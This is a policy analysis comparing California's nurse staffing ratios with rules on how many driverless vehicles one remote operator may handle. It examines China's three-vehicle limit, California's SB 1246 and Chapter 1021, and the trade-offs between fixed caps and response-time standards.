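When a staffing limit applies at all times, hospitals must also meet it during breaks. Four nurses can cover a general ward of 20 patients, but when one takes a break, the other three have almost seven patients each, so the hospital must bring in a relief nurse or a qualified supervisor who does no other work during that time. In the 2006 survey, 35 percent of Californian nurses said that their hospitals used more relief staff than before the law. On a typical day, 74 percent of them had half-hour breaks, compared with 51 percent of nurses in New Jersey and 45 percent in Pennsylvania. Breaks take up about a sixth of the operators' shift at May Mobility, so a similar rule there would require about six people on the rota for every five desks.

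On their last shift, 88 percent of Californian nurses on general wards and 85 percent in intensive care were within the limit. At first the state could only demand a plan to correct a violation. It can now fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, according to the California Hospital Association (2025). Staffing rose sharply in the years before those fines, which suggests that a clear numerical limit can change behaviour even when penalties are weak.

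Under the regulation, hospitals are expected to plan for routine rises in patient numbers. In an unpredictable healthcare emergency, a hospital over the limit must show that it promptly tried to restore the required staffing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California went further and allowed temporary waivers of the ratios. The protection was therefore weakest when nurses were busiest. A cap for remote operators would probably have the same weakness, because it would need a similar exception for events like the San Francisco blackout.

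### What carries over to remote operators

California's hospital staffing rule is most useful for remote driving because it combines a fixed minimum with a duty to add staff. In the earlier blackout example, the urban-peak team of seven met a cap of 15 vehicles per operator, but a duty to staff for the actual load would have required 17 operators to keep long waits below 1 percent. Inspectors could check the cap by counting operators and the duty by reviewing the company's request records. California already inspects hospitals in both ways. The California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022) describes state inspections of both the ratio on each ward and the written plan for meeting patients' needs.

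The evidence on deaths applies better to remote monitors than to remote assistants. A nurse is continuously responsible for particular patients and may be the first to notice that one is getting worse. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 33 percent of nurses in California said their workload made them miss changes in patients' conditions, compared with 41 percent in New Jersey and 37 percent in Pennsylvania. A remote monitor does similar work, but a remote assistant responds to requests, so adding assistants would only get requests answered sooner.

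The other large difference is that patients usually stay on a ward for hours or days, long enough for a nurse to learn about them, while a car passes a school quickly. Hospital tiers are therefore a precedent for caps that cover a whole district during school hours, but not for reassigning operators each time a car passes a school.

Nursing also changes more slowly than driving software. California has limited general wards to five patients per nurse since 2005, but a cap on vehicles per operator based on WeRide's 2024 staffing would have needed review within about a year.

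A regulator would also struggle to find out whether the cap worked. McHugh and colleagues had records for almost 490,000 patients, but deaths involving driverless cars are still too rare to reveal the effect of a staffing rule. The regulator would have to track late answers, wrong answers and blocked emergency crews instead. As with bedsores, the most careful company might report the most errors, so the regulator would need to set definitions and reporting checks before the cap began. Introducing the cap first in randomly chosen cities would give the regulator a fairer comparison than California or Queensland had.

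## Fixed ratios and response standards in law

California hospitals must meet a fixed minimum ratio of nurses to patients and add nurses when patients need more care. Laws on driverless vehicles have tended to use only one of these approaches. China limits how many taxis one remote operator may supervise. California considered a limit in the spring of 2026, then dropped it and kept a duty to respond immediately. Neither rule requires different remote staffing for different roads.

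### China's limit of three taxis per safety officer

The best-known limit comes from the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), dated 21 November of that year. Its tiers depend on the type of service:

| Service | Safety officer required |
|---|---|
| Buses and coaches | One on board, or a driver |
| Freight | One on board, in principle |
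| Taxis with conditional or high automation | One on board |
| Fully autonomous taxis | One remote officer for every three taxis at most, in designated areas and with the city's approval |

Road context affects only where each service may run. Driverless buses may use fixed routes on enclosed or simple roads, and taxis may operate where traffic conditions are good. Once a taxi is allowed on a street, the limit on vehicles per remote operator is the same outside a school as on an expressway. Local authorities may set stricter requirements than the ministry's, so a city could set a lower limit for school zones.

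The remote officer must know the routes and be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency. This work is much closer to remote driving than a Waymo assistant's is. That makes a limit of three vehicles easier to defend, because an officer who takes over one taxi leaves at most two others unattended.

The limit, read literally, may not cover today's robotaxis. Chinese standards distinguish high automation (Level 4) from full automation (Level 5). Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* describes Level 4 as handling all tasks within set areas without a driver, which is what current robotaxis do. On that reading, the guidelines require a person on board every robotaxi. Cities have evidently not applied the text this way, because companies already run taxis with nobody inside.

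The guidelines also remain a trial version. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had not found a final one when it published an English translation in October 2025. Newer local rules still use the number three, though, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists several of them. Its author compiled the guide with the help of language models and tells readers to check the official texts, so the details below also need checking against those texts.

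Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, has required at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles since 25 September 2026. Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October, start from one vehicle per remote officer and allow up to three with approval. Companies in Shanghai must also send someone to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, adds safeguards for motorways and expressways, but the guide does not report any change to the number of vehicles per officer.

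### Three vehicles in the rules, forty in the accounts

These limits are hard to reconcile with WeRide's 40 vehicles per operator or Pony.ai's 20. If all of WeRide's roughly 800 vehicles in China were in service, a limit of three per officer would require 267 officers on duty, compared with about 20 at WeRide's ratio.

One possible explanation is that the ministry's guidelines cover only vehicles that have passed the industry ministry's product approval, while many robotaxis run under separate permits for testing and demonstration. Cities may also have approved exceptions. Or the companies may not be counting the same staff as the legal limit does. A centre could have one assistant for every 40 cars to answer requests, and a larger group of safety officers to meet the legal limit. In that case, the figure of 40 would be a poor guide to the total wage bill. It is unclear from WeRide's public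 statements which explanation is right.

China's new national safety standard probably won't settle how many vehicles one remote operator may handle either. The government released the standard on 4 August 2026, and it becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027. According to Global Times, it requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a law firm's summary based on an AI translation of the draft, describes limits on what remote staff may do for Level 4 vehicles. They could help, for example, after a collision or malfunction, or at a passenger's request. The draft also required monitoring of the communication link.

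Sidley found most of the draft qualitative, with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" left undefined. Neither Sidley's summary nor The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* mentions a number of vehicles per operator. But if the final standard keeps remote staff out of most driving, there will be less reason to limit each of them to three vehicles.

Germany's 2021 law requires a technical supervisor who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle, and an authority must approve each operating area. Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023, with a permit and a designated person to oversee them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves much of the detail on operators to later regulations. Any of these countries, as well as Hong Kong and the Gulf states, might have a ratio in secondary rules or permit conditions, as Shanghai does.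 A company therefore isn't necessarily free to choose its own ratio when the statute doesn't set one.

### How California's ratio disappeared

California's Senate Bill 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese, began with both a ratio and a response duty. Its sponsor was SEIU California, a union of service workers. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the version of 24 March. That version allowed a robotaxi service at most three vehicles per remote assistant or remote driver at all times. It required remote staff to be able to respond immediately to every call and incident, and a field technician to reach an incident within 10 minutes. Like China's limit, the ratio depended on the type of service, covering passenger vehicles but not freight.

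In May, Cortese raised his bill's limit from three vehicles per operator to five, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). He also replaced the 10-minute rule with a requirement to reach the scene within 20 minutes at least 90 percent of the time. The Senate passed the bill by 27 votes to 9.

The ratio lasted until the California Assembly Committee on Transportation considered the bill on 22 June. In the committee's analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), staff recommended removing the ratio, and the bill went forward without it.

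| Version | Vehicles per remote operator | Field technicians |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 3 at most | On site within 10 minutes |
| May 2026, as amended in the Senate | 5 at most | On site within 20 minutes, 90 percent of the time |
| September 2026, as signed | No limit | Immediate dispatch, with guidelines on arrival times to follow |

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) noted that the bill still defined a term left over from the ratio, "autonomous passenger service vehicle", but no longer used it. The Assembly passed the bill by 65 votes to 11, and the governor signed it on 30 September as Chapter 1021.

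Some summaries are out of date. On 2 October, the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still listed a limit of three vehicles per operator and a requirement that all remote staff hold a Californian driving licence. The chaptered text further down the page contains neither. It requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but places no such requirement on remote assistants.

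### The committee's three reasons

The committee's staff argued that research showed one operator could safely handle more vehicles, that the technology would improve, and that a new 30-second response rule should be tried first.

The research was the Coventry study, which the committee's staff treated as recommending five vehicles per remote assistant. The study tested remote monitors rather than remote assistants, so it was a poor reason to either add or remove the ratio.

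The argument about technology is stronger, given how quickly WeRide's figure changed. It counts against writing a number into a statute, which only the legislature can amend, but less against letting the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, set a number and revise it every year.

The 30-second rule took effect on 1 July 2026, nine days after the hearing. A company must staff an emergency telephone line so that someone who knows the status of its vehicles answers within 30 seconds. A police officer or firefighter must be able to reach a person just as quickly through a device in the car. The industry's trade body, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, urged the legislature to see how the rule worked before setting any ratio.

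That rule covers calls from officials but not requests from the cars. If dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout had arrived at random over four hours and each had taken five minutes, four people who did nothing else could have answered 99.7 percent of them within 30 seconds, according to the queueing formula. Even so, Waymo's cars could have waited as long as they did. The rule would have spared a dispatcher 53 minutes on hold, but it can't replace a rule about the staff who answer the cars.

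The committee also called the $5,000 penalty for breaking the ratio too heavy for a young industry. Whether it is too heavy depends on what counts as one violation. A fleet of 800 cars would need 160 operators at five cars each, but only 19 at Waymo's ratio of 43. At $30 an hour, the 141 extra operators would cost $4,230 an hour. If the state counted a day's shortfall as one violation, a company would save money by paying the penalty instead of hiring them.

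### What supporters and opponents argued

Cortese argued that remote operators were "responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time" and that emergency crews could not wait for understaffed centres. SEIU based much of its argument on the blackout, and also argued that remote jobs should be in the United States because the vehicles replace drivers there. The firefighters' union told the Senate Judiciary Committee that San Francisco's fire department had reported more than 70 cases in 2023 of driverless vehicles interfering at active fire or medical scenes.

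These incidents show that stuck cars endanger people, but only the blackout might be evidence that too many vehicles per operator caused the problem. In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City. Senator Dave Cortese's office says that nobody could redirect it and that a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. More remote staff would have helped only if the car could have followed their directions.

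Opponents objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, called a single ratio for both roles arbitrary and unconnected to performance measures such as requests for assistance per hour, trip or mile.

Both criticisms are right. A cap of three could be far too loose for operators who drive vehicles remotely and needlessly strict for those who answer an occasional question. But none of the companies would tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles request help. If the industry objects to a ratio because it ignores the number of requests, it should be willing to give regulators that number.

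The trade association also argued that the bill had no equivalent elsewhere in the United States and would conflict with rules that were about to take effect. This was a fair reason to coordinate the two sets of rules. It justifies waiting for evidence only if the new rules produce evidence about remote staffing, and the law that eventually passed is weak on that point.

### What Chapter 1021 requires

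From 1 July 2028, a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to run at once. It derives that number from its own design, hazard analysis and capacity planning, and Chapter 1021 doesn't require the DMV to approve it. A company that had never considered a citywide blackout could plan for a small number of sessions and still have the capacity its plan required. The duty concerns network links, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that a remote operator will be available.

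The company must also ensure, through its "staffing and assignments", that remote assistants or remote drivers can respond immediately whenever a vehicle or person requests their support. The exception is a wider telecommunications failure that cuts off the vehicle. During the blackout, this exception would have excused Waymo for cars that lost their mobile connection, but not for requests that got through and then waited in a queue.

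The statute does not define "immediately". Even with the seven operators in the urban-peak example, about 1.5 percent of requests, or three an hour, would wait at least briefly. Only one operator for every car could guarantee that no request ever waited, and the legislature had just rejected a far looser ratio. The DMV or a court will have to decide how much waiting the word allows. Until then, the rule could be almost impossible to meet or very easy, depending on the interpretation.

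Enforcement is also weaker for remote staff than for field crews. A city can seek up to $5,000 when a company fails to dispatch a technician immediately, and up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Neither penalty covers a slow answer from a remote assistant. The statute's main check on remote staffing is that the DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit until the company certifies that it complies. Heavy trucks are exempt from the certification, although the staffing duty still applies to them.

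Companies must send the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how they handled crashes, obstructions and requests from officials. Companies do not have to report how long cars waited for answers to ordinary requests, the one measurement that would show whether they meet California's response standard. Earlier versions of the rules would also have required data on the staffing and assignments of remote assistants, but the current version does not. The DMV could get the wait times by asking for request logs when companies apply to renew or expand their permits.

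### Where Californian law considers the road

Chapter 1021 requires the DMV to adopt guidelines by July 2028 on how soon a field technician should arrive after an official asks for one. The DMV must consider whether the area is urban, suburban, rural or remote, and whether the incident is on a freeway, at an intersection, in a busy corridor or on an evacuation route. It must also consider how serious the incident is, how large and concentrated the fleet is, and whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once.

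Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to setting tiers by road. The list does not include schools, but the department may add other safety factors.

These times will be hard to set for freeways. The bill's opponents said the original 10-minute rule was impossible there, and cited a stretch of Interstate 40 with 63 miles between exits 50 and 78. California numbers its exits by mile, so the real distance should be about 28 miles, but a technician driving at 65 mph would still need 26 minutes to cover it. A realistic standard would give technicians longer to reach remote freeways, where a car stopped in a lane is in the most danger. The DMV could allow this extra time while requiring the company to alert the highway patrol at once.

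The DMV can also directly restrict how a company operates its vehicles. Under its 2018 regulations, it could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke the rules. Since 28 April 2026, it can also reduce the number of vehicles a company runs each day in a given area, shorten its hours, exclude types of road or weather, or require a person on board under certain conditions. The company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem. The November 2026 order that took Waymo off the state's freeways restricted the company by type of road.

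A fleet restriction can work like a temporary cap on the number of vehicles per operator. If a company has 20 operators on duty for 800 cars and the DMV halves the fleet, the number of vehicles per operator falls from 40 to 20. But the company could then send half the operators home, and the number would return to 40. An order meant to improve support would also have to set staffing levels.

### How caps compare with response standards

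A cap on vehicles per operator is simpler to inspect than a response standard. China's guidelines require vehicles to transmit their operating status to local authorities in real time, so an official can count the vehicles in service without asking the company. If the control centre also reported which operators were logged in, the official could calculate the number of vehicles per operator at any minute. For a response standard, the regulator must first define when a request begins, what counts as an answer, and whether the wait includes the time an operator spends understanding the scene.

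Companies could manipulate either rule. Under a cap, they might count trainees, supervisors or people on breaks as assistants. They might also count the same person twice, because one pool can serve cars in several states, each with its own limit. Under a response standard, a company could acknowledge every request within a second and deal with it later. It could also reprogram its cars to wait longer before asking for help, which would reduce late answers but leave cars stuck for longer. Measuring how long cars stand still in traffic would help expose this, because police, bus drivers and city cameras can see stopped cars.

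Caps go out of date faster than response standards, as WeRide's staffing suggests. If the companies' figures are comparable with China's limit of three, the industry no longer follows that limit, and officials have either granted exceptions or stopped enforcing it. A response standard lasts longer because the acceptable wait depends on the street and the people on it, but it still needs occasional review. A 30-second wait might be reasonable for a telephone call about one stalled car but too long for a call about 50.

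Neither a fixed ratio nor a response standard works well by itself in a surge. In the earlier blackout example, a service complied with its cap while cars waited 26 minutes. Under a response standard, that wait would at least have counted as a failure, but a penalty months later wouldn't have cleared the street. It is better to plan for the largest number of simultaneous requests, as Chapter 1021 requires for communications, provided that someone outside the company checks the plan.

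A strict cap on vehicles per operator could do harm in a disaster. Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes requiring companies to maintain a fleet large enough for emergencies. But if an earthquake kept operators at home, the cap would force a company to withdraw cars just when people needed to leave.

The choice also determines who bears the burden of proof. Under a cap, a company that wants more vehicles per operator must persuade the regulator that this is safe, while under a response standard the regulator usually has to show that the company failed, often after an incident. Smith and Wansley describe a similar difference between Europe and the United States. In 2022, both accepted a United Nations text on using scientific evidence when new technology affects road safety. The Americans took it to mean that regulation should follow real-world data, and the Europeans that regulation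 should come first.

Smith and Wansley also warn that new requirements become harder to impose as robotaxis spread and gain popularity. This weakens the case for waiting, but it supports demanding data early more than setting a limit early, because a limit chosen without data may be wrong by a factor of ten. At least one company, Waymo, already tracks its requests.

### Default caps that a company can relax

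A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a default cap for each tier and letting a company exceed it after proving that it responds fast enough. Shanghai already does something similar, allowing one vehicle per officer by default and up to three with approval. A version based on response times would have no fixed maximum, and the company would have to justify each increase with its own records.

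A stricter response standard takes more evidence to verify. If 300 independent requests are all answered on time, a regulator can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are answered late. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are late takes about 3,000 requests, all answered on time. In the school-zone example, 100 cars make 400 requests an hour, so with two hours of school traffic a day they would make 3,000 requests in four days. A company with ten cars would need almost eight weeks of school days.

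Late answers tend to cluster, though, so those calculations are too optimistic. Even a thousand requests from a quiet Tuesday are little help in predicting response times on the night of a concert. The record should cover several months and include the busiest hours, which the regulator should examine separately.

This approach would solve the problem of fleet size. In the urban-peak example, the company with 100 cars already needs seven operators to meet the waiting-time target. A default cap of 15 vehicles per operator would require the same number, so the company would gain little from an exception. A company with 1,000 cars would need 67 operators under the default but could meet the same target with 34, so it could apply to run about 29 vehicles per operator.

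But those 34 operators would have much less spare capacity. Requests would exceed what they could handle at 1.36 times the usual rate, compared with 2.7 times for 67 operators. If the regulator required the company to meet the target even when requests doubled, the company would need 61 operators, or one for about every 16 vehicles, and would save only 6 operators instead of 33.

An exception therefore needs a surge test as well as a record of ordinary days. The company could pass the test by keeping extra operators on standby, showing that its cars can clear a junction without an operator's answer, or reducing the number of requests, as Waymo did after the blackout. Any of these might cost less than keeping 61 people on duty, and the regulator would have no reason to prefer one if the cars cleared the road equally well.

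The cap should rise in steps, because good results at 15 vehicles per operator don't prove that 29 is safe. The company might run at 20 for three months, then at 25. If it missed the target, the cap would return to the default of 15 until the company had corrected the problem. It could not hire and train 33 more operators immediately, so it would have to cut its fleet from 1,000 cars to the 510 that its 34 operators could handle. California's DMV already has the power to order such a reduction.

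Reviewing all this would take staff time, but there are few companies to review. In July 2026, only three had a DMV permit to deploy driverless vehicles, and only one of those could run a commercial passenger service. Officials could also audit a sample of requests instead of every log. China's guidelines refer to a method in which officials choose both companies and inspectors at random and publish the results, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection or expect a lenient one.

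A remote driver should be limited to one vehicle while driving it, whatever the response times. For remote monitors, an unnoticed problem is a greater danger than a slow response, so a company that wants to exceed the cap for monitors should have to show how many problems its monitors miss. For assistants near schools, the regulator would have to count wrong answers as well as late ones. Otherwise, the assistant's mistaken "No" about the school bus in Austin, if it came quickly, would have helped Waymo qualify for more vehicles per operator.
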